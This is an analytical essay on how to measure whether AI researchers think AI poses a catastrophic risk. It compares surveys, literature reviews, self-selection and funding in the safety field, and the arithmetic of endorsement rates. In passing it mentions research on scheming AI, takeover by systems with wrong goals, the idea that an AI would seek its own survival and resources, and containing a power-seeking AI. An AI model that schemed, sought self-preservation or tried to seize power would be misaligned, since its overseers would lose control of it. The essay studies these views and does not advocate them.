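The best-known survey of publishing AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, two general AI conferences or a leading machine learning journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the 2,778 responses. A study coding the AI literature would draw on papers from largely the same venues, so the survey shows the views of some researchers whose papers take no position on catastrophic risk.

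Respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* received one of three questions, assigned at random:

- the question that Kauk later put to language models, on the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment;
- the probability of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems";
- the first question again, limited to the next 100 years.

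The median answer was 5% to the first and third questions and 10% to the second. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher than the total, as it is here. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question. But a change of wording was enough to double the median, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

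The median means that the researcher in the middle of the range gives disaster a 5% chance. Grace warns against reading it as the share of researchers who expect disaster. The mean answer to the first question was much higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

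About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If a respondent's abstract includes an enthusiastic sentence about the future of AI, a coder would be wrong to infer that the respondent dismissed the risk.

The answers have also changed over time. In each wave, researchers divided 100% among five possible outcomes of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The share who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers a further wave in 2024, describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

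At least half of the respondents to the survey's main question gave 5% or more, so they would endorse the target statement with the 1% threshold. Yet probably well under 2% of capabilities abstracts mention catastrophe at all. If the survey is even roughly right, a great many papers that don't mention catastrophe have authors who would endorse the statement when asked, so silence can't be evidence that the field dismisses the risk. The survey answers also vary too widely for researchers to be silent because they all agree.

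### Whether the survey is right

About 85% of the researchers contacted did not reply, and nobody knows what they would have answered. Half of the people who answered the main question gave 5% or more. The true share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from about 7.5%, if every non-respondent would have given less than 5%, to 92.5%, if they all would have given at least 5%.

The truth is very unlikely to be near either limit, but the direction of any bias is in dispute. A reader of Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers who aren't concerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the method, gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect:

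- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions on extinction.
- Only 10.3% called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs.
- The median was still 5% among people who had given those impacts little or very little thought.

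The last point is the most persuasive, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to raise the alarm about it. But if these people give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what researchers write when they want to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk gives a sense of what strong self-selection can do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the same question, given before the event began, was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because the audience was not made up of AI researchers and answered more than two years later. But the size of the difference suggests that any selection among the researchers was much weaker.

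Other critics object to the questions. Dietterich read the survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation. She was partly right, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as the average invitee to take part.

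### What researchers say when asked for a worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024 they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

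They sent invitations to 99,516 people who had written papers on a large preprint site, chosen at random from four AI-related categories. The sample was broader than Grace's and included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 answered the open question. The team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three.

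| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The headline result, 3.4% for existential risk, depends heavily on how the coders divided the categories. Someone who feared that AI would make high-stakes decisions without sharing human interests went under alignment and control, and someone who feared humanity's eventual disempowerment went under disempowerment. Adding these two categories, plus advanced AI and unspecified safety, to the 3.4% gives at most 12%, since some answers may be in more than one category. Some of the people worried about malicious use may also have had engineered pandemics in mind, although one whom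 the team quotes was explicitly not worried about rogue superintelligence. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that it was subjective and that the 3% figure gives an incomplete picture.

The response rate was only 7.6% by O'Donovan and colleagues' count, which includes everyone who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% are in the final dataset, because the team also required a "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts uses the 4.3% figure when it compares the two surveys, and criticises the UCL team for reporting no effort to reduce or measure bias from people who didn't reply. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

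### Why the two surveys differ

In one survey, the typical researcher gives human extinction or something similar a 5% chance. In the other, about one in thirty names it as their main worry. The same person could easily give extinction a 5% chance and name something else as their main worry. They expect extinction not to happen, but may be nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation, because it already does, and many people will choose a harm they can see when asked what worries them most.

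The questions also differ in how much they prompt respondents. Grace and colleagues asked for a probability of extinction, so even people who had never considered it had to give one. The UCL team offered no examples, so respondents would name extinction only if they thought of it themselves and ranked it above their other concerns. The first method probably overstates how much researchers think about catastrophe, and the second understates how many of them think it possible.

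A rough comparison shows how large the gap is. About 38% of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, on the wording that produced the lowest share. If the researchers in the UCL sample held the same views, and everyone who named existential risk came from that group, then only about 9% of the group named it:

3.4 / 38 ≈ 9%

The other 91% would have given a one-in-ten chance or more to something like human extinction but named a different main worry. They may not take the probabilities they write down entirely seriously, or they may find it hard to stay worried about something so remote from their daily work.

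The UCL result is good evidence that existential risk is not what most researchers think of first. It does not support the headline of Karanam's article, which says the survey suggests that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. The open question allowed only one answer, and someone whose main worry is unemployment may also be concerned about extinction.

An abstract resembles the UCL question more than Grace's, because nobody prompts its authors to consider catastrophe and they have to fit any mention of it alongside everything else they want to report. The UCL team did at least ask about worries, so coders should expect mentions of catastrophe to be rarer in abstracts than the 3.4% in that survey, even if most of the papers' authors would put the risk above 1%.

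### Newer evidence

Both surveys are now more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That figure can't be generalized to the field, because the group was small and the interviews were about automation. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities.

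*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People can support that policy because they worry about job losses or cyberattacks, as well as extinction. But if the survey is representative, it makes it even harder to infer from a paper's silence that its authors see nothing to worry about.

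## Who writes the papers that take a position

If a study calculates its endorsement rate only from papers that take a position, the rate depends on the few authors who do so. People who think a danger is real have more reason to write about it than people who think it imaginary. This is self-selection, in which people enter a field or write on a question partly because of the view they already hold.

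### What a narrow search finds

The broadest review of this literature is by Jehn and colleagues. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents that use "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. They grouped documents that cite many of the same works, although about half had too few references in common with the rest to be grouped.

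The number of documents on catastrophic risk grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and around a quarter of them were mainly about AI. At the 2023 rate, that is roughly 40 documents a year on catastrophic risk from AI, a tiny fraction of all AI publications.

Jehn and colleagues report that a small set of authors wrote many of the articles, but this concentration comes from two groups of documents, one on the foundations of the field and one on food security after a disaster. No such small set dominates the AI group. Authors across the field are still fairly uniform in gender and location. About 75% are men, and those in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications.

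Most of the AI documents examine dangers, and some argue that other people overstate them. Jehn and colleagues give no count for either side, and several of the papers they describe would be hard to code:

- Carlsmith (2022) concludes that AI poses an existential risk and gives a 5% probability of extinction. This is a clear endorsement.
- Goertzel (2015) finds the arguments of two prominent writers on AI risk, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, logical, but says that they confuse what is possible with what is likely.
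- Hadshar (2023) finds no actual example so far of an AI system seeking power, and concludes that people should be less confident about the risk but still concerned.

Bareis and colleagues cover only AI. Their 81 papers are what remained, after three steps, of the 74 records in Web of Science and 159 in Scopus that their search found in September 2024:

233 records − 45 duplicates = 188

188 − 78 rejected on their abstracts = 110

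110 − 29 rejected on a full reading = 81

One review of arguments about existential risk left out articles that mention it only briefly. That suited its purpose, but a coding study should keep them, because a sentence about catastrophe in a paper on something else may be the best available sign of what less committed researchers think.

The review doesn't count positions, and it reports its other findings in words like "few" and "many". Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans. A considerable proportion link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Calculations of how probable a catastrophe is, or when it might come, are very common, but almost no paper discusses the chips, money and politics that advanced AI would depend on.

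The reviewers call critical voices a "stark exception". They name at least five critical papers, but not all of these reject the risk, so dividing five by 81 would not give a rejection rate. One attacks longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Another compares an uncontrollable AI with capitalism and argues that the corporate market already manipulates people better than any human could.

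Bareis and colleagues have published the list of all 81 papers, so two coders could find the real rate in a few days. They would very probably record many more endorsements than rejections. Interpreting that result requires knowing how the authors came to write about the subject.

### Entry and funding

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper uses an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how someone joins this community. The student wonders about the ethics of AI, joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers online forums about AI and the future of humanity. Discussions on the forums inspire the student to make a career of reducing the risk from AI. The student then joins a company that builds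 language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

A student may accept the case for AI risk from reading forums before doing any research on it. If most authors started this way, their endorsements would reflect what they had read there more than what they found in their work.

Ahmed and colleagues think four activities sustain the community and reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. For example, a forecast that very powerful AI will arrive soon can make a career in safety look urgent, and the people drawn to that career may write papers that later forecasters use. Their account makes this route into the field plausible, but they don't measure how many researchers took it.

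Stigma probably made selection stronger in the field's early years. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that most academics regarded alignment as fringe until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Few researchers would have tolerated that suspicion to work on a danger they didn't believe in.

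Alignment research is now fashionable, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. An ambitious student with no particular fear of catastrophe might well apply, so recent entrants probably hold more varied views than people who entered the field ten years ago.

Donors can strengthen selection if they mainly support people who share their concerns. According to Transformer, government agencies have limited interest in alignment research, so most non-profits in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. Many of these donors have strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very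 powerful AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which still criticises the field's closeness.

The 2026 classification of papers from three large conferences gives a rough idea of how common such backing is. Its makers searched the text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 papers (26%) had a confirmed link to at least one name on the list. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers (5%), and the next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten.

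The 26% doesn't measure how many authors depend on worried donors, because the list includes AI companies. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Some of these researchers may have joined to build better products. The search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

More importantly, the count covers all kinds of safety papers, including hundreds on interpretability that may never mention a catastrophe. A study of endorsement would need to measure the share with such backing only among papers that take a position. Nobody has published that figure, and it could be much higher than 26%.

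### Staying, and speaking the language

There is less evidence about who stays in the field. Transformer describes a small world, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, funders, friends and partners are often the same people. A researcher there who came to doubt the risk might lose a job, a grant and part of their social life. Recruitment can also favor people already in these circles. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to deal with someone he already knows than with a stranger from the internet.

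These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who left. The people who stay don't all agree, either. In the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, conducted in 2023 and early 2024, the most common account of how AI could cause an existential disaster was a takeover by a system with the wrong goals. But some interviewees challenged the assumptions behind that account, and some put more weight on instability or extreme inequality. They might still endorse the target statement, because it covers any route to catastrophe.

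Closeness can also affect how researchers already in the field read their evidence. A team quoted by Transformer compares research on scheming AI with studies of ape language 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language saw more of it than was there. The team thinks a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that their real concern about AI could lead them to over-interpret what a model does. If so, coders would count more endorsements in these papers than the experiments justify.

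The search terms also affect which papers a review finds. Jehn and colleagues observe that almost everyone who writes "global catastrophic risk" specializes in the subject, whereas "existential risk" can also mean a threat to one patient or one industry. Searching for these terms can miss a lot of relevant research, such as work on nuclear war. Scholars have studied nuclear war for decades, and it could plainly kill a large part of humanity, but research on it did not form a group of its own in the review. Those scholars had their own vocabulary long before anyone coined the newer terms.

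A literature search can reproduce its designers' idea of the field. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge keeps a bibliography of research on existential and global catastrophic risks. Its researchers started with the search terms from an earlier bibliography, checked which publications in that bibliography their search had missed, and added terms that would find them. They also trained a neural network on abstracts they had already labelled, so that it could recognise relevant ones.

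This method is good at finding papers like those already on the list, but less good at finding papers by critics who write about "AI hype" and cite none of the usual works. The inclusion rules are still fair to both sides. A paper arguing that the probability of extinction is tiny would qualify, and the search terms include "doomsday" and "apocalypse", which critics use at least as readily as believers.

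Where researchers choose to publish may have the opposite effect and remove endorsements. Jehn and colleagues cite an attempt to gather AI research from many kinds of source, which found only a small fraction of it in ordinary academic channels. One reason is urgency. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects a dramatic advance within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing.

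Companies can remove endorsements too. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If that is accurate, some warnings never reached an abstract. Self-selection by authors probably raises the endorsement rate overall, but company pressure would lower it.

### Why sceptics seldom write papers

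The sceptical case about AI catastrophe appears mostly outside research journals, because researchers who find a catastrophe implausible usually have more rewarding things to do than write a paper saying so. It is hard to design an experiment showing that something will not happen, and an interview takes an hour and reaches more people than a paper.

Swoboda and colleagues had to reconstruct the arguments they assess from such material. They used an editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and a news report quoting Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, for the Distraction Argument, which is about the neglect of present harm. A sample of research abstracts would include none of these.

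Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes an even clearer example, from a panel of experts that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked in 2009 to consider fears about the long-term future of AI. The panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and about large-scale loss of control. A coder could easily classify this statement, but it appeared in the panel's conclusions and not in a research paper.

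Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, lists 35 objections to worrying about it. Many would not count as rejections of the target statement. Someone who says that very powerful AI is too far off to matter may still think it dangerous. People who hold other views on the list, such as "AI Can't be Safe", "Let's Gamble" and "Let the Smarter Beings Win", seem to accept the danger. Plain rejections, such as that superintelligence is impossible or would probably not be catastrophic, are less common. Coders would therefore find fewer rejections than one might expect, even if everyone who holds these objections published a paper.

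Yampolskiy compares AI risk scepticism with climate denial and describes deniers as contradicting a scientific consensus. He places this consensus "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and cites open letters, industry coalitions and the growth of safety research centres as evidence. People choose whether to sign letters and join centres, so this evidence has the same self-selection problem that a measure of consensus would have to solve.

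Some scholars do reject catastrophic risk in writing. Bareis and colleagues suspect that critics publish outside the two indexes the team searched, and the works it cites are consistent with this. The team cites two works for the view that AI beyond human control is scientifically unfounded: an article by Gebru and Émile Torres in the online journal *First Monday* and a paper from a conference on AI, ethics and society. It also cites a *Scientific American* essay in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna urge readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

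Sampling only safety papers would miss most of the critics who work in AI ethics, because safety and ethics researchers seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations in their network of safety and ethics authors were between people in the same field. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Adding ethics papers to the sample would bring in more critics, but it might not add much criticism to code, because ethics papers rarely use terms for catastrophic risk.

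People who believe in the risk also think there are few sceptical papers because the sceptical arguments are weak. Swoboda and colleagues do find gaps in the Distraction Argument. One of its premises is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think the success of ChatGPT explains it better. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

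One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the objection is sound regardless. Still, weak arguments can't be the whole explanation. If Bareis and colleagues are even partly right about the 81 papers they read, journals have readily published weak arguments *for* the risk.

### Three replies

Defenders of the literature on AI risk can point out that climate scientists choose their field too. People who care about the planet are presumably more likely than others to study the atmosphere, and few people think this discredits the climate consensus.

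This is a fair warning against dismissing a field just because its members chose it. But a climate scientist who doubts that humans are causing warming still has plenty to study. Roy Spencer, the sceptic whose papers Cook's volunteers rated, has made a career in the field. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe impossible has very little reason to make a career of preventing one. Climate science also has temperature records that outsiders can check, whereas AI researchers disagree about a forecast.

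Another reply is that the evidence may have persuaded people to join the field. A doctor who becomes convinced that a neglected disease is dangerous may specialise in it, and few people would call that bias. The doctor's choice is a sign of how strong the evidence looked to someone who was free to ignore it.

Geoffrey Hinton fits this pattern better than he fits the story of the student group. He was already famous for his work on neural networks when he left Google in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues report that he left mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. But one case doesn't show how common persuasion by evidence is. The imaginary student in the account by Ahmed and colleagues would also say the arguments were convincing. It is hard for an observer, and sometimes for the person involved, to tell whether that person weighed the evidence or absorbed the opinions of new friends.

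The most concrete reply concerns newcomers. According to the 2026 classification, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a tracked organisation or funder behind them. In 2026 it was 150 of the 954 whose text was available:

5 / 9 ≈ 56%

150 / 954 ≈ 16%

Most safety papers now come from authors with no visible tie to the older community. Even if the search missed some ties, donors and training programmes can't have selected most of the people now writing about safety.

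The reply would be stronger if newcomers also wrote most of the papers that take a position. They may not, since someone can study jailbreaks without having a view on extinction. A coder could easily check this by comparing how often authors with and without tracked backing describe a catastrophic risk in papers on the same topic, such as red-teaming. If the two groups did so equally often, the case for strong selection by funders would look weak. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because the backed authors might be more worried, better informed or more used to writing for readers who share their concerns.

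### Learning or selection

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows why such a difference is hard to interpret. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. They rated how familiar they were with ideas from machine learning and from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average answers to four of the statements.

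| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

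The safety researchers were far more worried than the other respondents. There were only ten of them, about 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship in Cambridge that funded the survey, so their averages can't represent safety researchers in general.

Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would pursue things like resources and its own survival. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

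Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Yampolskiy calls many sceptical AI researchers the "wrong experts", because knowing how to build a system doesn't mean knowing how to make it safe.

But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, so familiarity would go with concern even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that knowing more about machine learning reduces concern, since Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

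His survey includes one test that could separate learning from selection. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Because the assignment was random, any later difference in opinion would have to come from the reading. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

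That is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 for each text. A semester of study might persuade sceptics whom a short extract doesn't.

Surveys of philosophers' belief in God raise the same problem. A post on the blog Skeptic Ink cites a 2009 survey in which 72.8% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 72.3% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The post quotes two possible explanations from the writer Adriano Mannino. Philosophers of religion may know the arguments better and find those for God's existence stronger overall, or religious people may be more likely to enter the field.

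First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012) describes a survey in which the philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers to rate the strength of eight arguments against theism. Their own religious belief was the best predictor of their ratings, but specialising in philosophy of religion still made a difference after she adjusted for belief. Specialists may have learned something that changed how they judged the arguments, or people who already found certain arguments strong or weak may have been drawn to the specialism. A comparison made at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations, however carefully one adjusts for belief.

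This comparison is awkward for both sides of the AI debate. If we should trust safety researchers about catastrophe simply because they have studied it most, we should also trust philosophers of religion about God. Dismissing safety researchers simply because they chose their field would mean dismissing cancer specialists who say that smoking is dangerous.

To separate learning from selection, researchers would need to know what people believed before they specialised. MATS would be a good place to study this because it turns away most of its applicants. Researchers could ask every applicant to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, ask again two years later, and compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If the two groups began with similar views and the admitted group became more worried, the programme probably changed their minds, through either evidence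 or the influence of peers. If both groups were already very worried when they applied, most of the selection had happened before the programme taught them anything.

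## The endorsement rates such a study could report, and how to make them informative

Whoever runs a coding study has to choose which percentage to report. The choice matters more for AI than it did for climate science because so few AI papers take a position on catastrophic risk.

### Seven percentages from one set of papers

The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro examined accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, of which 1,282 were safety papers under their narrow definition. Suppose coders found that 60 of the safety abstracts endorse the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk, two abstracts outside safety reject it, and the other 20,098 take no position.

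| What the study reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements among all papers | 60 / 20,160 | 0.3% |
| Rejections among all papers | 2 / 20,160 | 0.01% |
| Endorsements among safety papers | 60 / 1,282 | 4.7% |
| Endorsements among papers with a position | 60 / 62 | 96.8% |
| Endorsements among all papers, if every safety paper endorses by implication | 1,282 / 20,160 | 6.4% |
| Endorsements among papers with a position, on the same assumption | 1,282 / 1,284 | 99.8% |
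| Acceptance among all papers, if silence counts as acceptance | 20,158 / 20,160 | 99.99% |

Someone who wanted to raise the alarm could truthfully write that 97% of AI papers with a position on catastrophic risk consider it real, the same figure as in climate science, without mentioning that only 62 papers took a position. A sceptic could truthfully write that fewer than one AI paper in 300 considers the risk real, and that even among safety papers 95% do not endorse that view, without mentioning that only two papers disagreed. A study could make both statements harder to misuse by printing the raw counts (60 endorse, 2 reject, 20,098 silent) next to every percentage.

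The 96.8% is also much less certain than the similar climate figure. Silva and Oduro give a Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty in a proportion, for each main result. The interval runs from 89% to 99% for 60 papers out of 62, but only from 96.5% to 97.5% for the 4,014 climate abstracts with a position. These intervals don't account for coding mistakes, which could cause larger errors. If the coders had missed rejections in ten of the silent abstracts, or one in 2,000, the correct rate would be 60 out of 72, or 83%.

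Counting people instead of papers would change the result again. In the climate study, endorsing abstracts had 3.4 authors on average and rejecting abstracts had 2.0, which helps explain why the endorsement rate was 97.1% among papers but 98.4% among authors. If the 60 endorsing AI papers had five authors each, the two rejecting papers had two each, and nobody appeared twice, the rate among authors would be 300 out of 304, or 98.7%. The rate could also fall if a few prolific people had written most of the 60 endorsing papers.

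### Why 97% of papers need not mean 97% of researchers

The endorsement rate among papers that take a position depends on how many researchers accept the claim and how readily each side publishes its opinion. A short derivation shows the effect of each factor.

Suppose a field has N researchers, and a share p of them accept the target statement. Someone who accepts it publishes a paper with a position with probability a. Someone who rejects it does so with probability b. Nobody writes more than one such paper, and everyone writes what they believe. Then, on average:

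endorsing papers = N × p × a

rejecting papers = N × (1 − p) × b

The rate R is the endorsing papers divided by the total, and N cancels:

R = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A reader of the study knows R and wants p. Writing k for the ratio a/b and rearranging gives:

p = R / (R + k(1 − R))

So the reader also needs k, which measures how much more likely an accepter is than a rejecter to publish a position. Here is what a rate of 97% would mean for different values of k:

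| Accepters' chance of publishing a position, relative to rejecters' (k) | Share of researchers who accept the statement (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 32 | 50% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

The same published result could occur whether nearly all researchers, half of them or a small minority hold the position. Treating 97% of papers as 97% of researchers assumes that k is 1. In AI, k is probably much higher because of the causes of self-selection, though nobody has measured it.

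When both probabilities are tiny, a small difference between them can produce a ratio of 30 or 100. Suppose the 20,160 papers came from 20,160 different researchers, half of whom accept the statement. The 60 endorsements would then mean that 0.6% of accepters published a position, and the two rejections that 0.02% of rejecters did. Over 99% of each group would be silent. Their colleagues would not notice that one group was 30 times as outspoken as the other, yet that ratio alone would turn an even split into an endorsement rate of 96.8%.

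Climate research has the same gap in principle. If each paper counts as one researcher, acceptance of human-caused warming could be anywhere from 32.6%, if every silent climate author rejected it, to 99.0%, if every one accepted it. The equivalent range for the AI example is 0.3% to 99.99%, which rules out almost nothing.

Independent surveys of climate experts, which find 97 to 98% acceptance, narrow the range of k. Putting those figures into the formula with the 97.1% that Cook and colleagues found gives a k between about 0.7 and 1, so climate scientists who accept the claim seem no more likely to publish a position than those who reject it. For AI, if the half of AI Impacts' respondents who answered 5% or more count as accepters, the invented rate of 96.8% would imply a k of about 30. Interpreting an endorsement rate therefore requires a survey, and a reader who trusts the survey might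 fairly question whether the endorsement rate adds anything.

Such a study can add something if it measures more than the endorsement rate. Several design changes would help, each addressing a different unknown.

### Asking the authors

The most useful change is to ask authors both what their paper says about the target statement and whether they accept that statement themselves. Cook and colleagues asked only about the paper. With both answers, researchers could estimate p, a and b directly instead of guessing at the ratio. The answers about papers would also show how often coders had missed an implicit endorsement or imagined one.

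The survey needn't be large. In the example, a team could write to one author from each of the 62 papers with a position and from each of 2,000 silent papers chosen at random. If 15% replied, as in the AI Impacts survey, the team would get 300 answers from the silent papers, enough to estimate the share who accept the statement to within about six percentage points if the people who replied are typical. The team should pick each paper's author at random, because a doctoral student and a supervisor can hold opposite opinions about catastrophe and still agree on the abstract.

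The weak point, as in any survey, is the assumption that respondents are typical. But the team would know what everyone who didn't reply had published, so it could check whether respondents were more likely than others to work on safety, and adjust for it. It could also choose 100 of the 1,700 researchers with silent papers who hadn't answered, and phone or pay them until most did. If they accepted the statement about as often as the first 300 respondents, non-response would be much less of a worry.

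Even a perfect response rate would establish only what authors believe, not how carefully they had thought about it.

### Separate samples for capabilities, safety and ethics

A single rate for all AI papers mixes groups of very different sizes. Of the 20,160 papers, 1,282 were about safety, 1,213 were about ethics and 17,665 were about neither. Most of the last group are capabilities papers, but some are on reliability. A random sample of 1,200 papers would include about 76 on safety and 72 on ethics. In the example, that sample would contain only three or four endorsements.

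If the study instead drew 1,200 papers from each group, it would find about 56 endorsements, all in safety papers. Reporting a separate rate for each of the three groups would show readers this concentration. They could still calculate a rate for the whole field by weighting each group's rate by the group's true size.

The choice of conferences would affect the groups unequally. Leaving out the three conferences on ethics and society would remove 2% of the safety papers from 2025 but 31% of the ethics papers, which could exclude many of the most likely critics.

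Separate samples can still miss rare rejections. If both rejecting abstracts were among the 17,665, a sample of 1,200 would most likely contain neither. Finding them requires searching the whole collection, which a language model could do in two passes. Silva and Oduro told theirs to keep doubtful papers on the first pass, because a more careful second pass could remove papers kept by mistake but couldn't recover any that had been dropped. A study of catastrophic risk could do the same, and have people read every abstract the model flagged and a random selection of the rest.

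Sampling by group shows which groups the stated opinions come from. It doesn't show what the silent authors in any group think, or whether safety researchers became worried before or after they entered the field.

### Papers whose argument depends on the statement

Another option is to discard the papers to which catastrophe is irrelevant. Coders would check whether each paper's argument depends on the target statement being true or on its being false. They would drop a paper on training image classifiers faster, because its argument makes sense either way. They would keep a plan for containing an AI system that is trying to seize power, and an argument that governments should ignore the risk because it is negligible.

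This would make silence much more informative. If a paper's argument needs the statement but the paper never mentions it, the authors probably take it for granted, as in the soil-carbon example. Cook and colleagues suggested a similar approach for climate research, measuring agreement separately according to how closely papers relate to the cause of warming.

But including only safety papers that deal mainly with catastrophe would make self-selection worse. Nearly all of them would endorse the statement, so the rate would approach 100% whatever the rest of the field thought. The sample would also be small, because few safety papers have that focus.

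Coders would also struggle with research done as a precaution. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at one in a thousand might still think containment worth studying. A paper on containment written for that reason depends on the claim that a catastrophe is possible, but not on the claim that its probability is at least 1%, so coders would have to apply the test separately to each version of the target statement.

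### Evidence instead of conclusions

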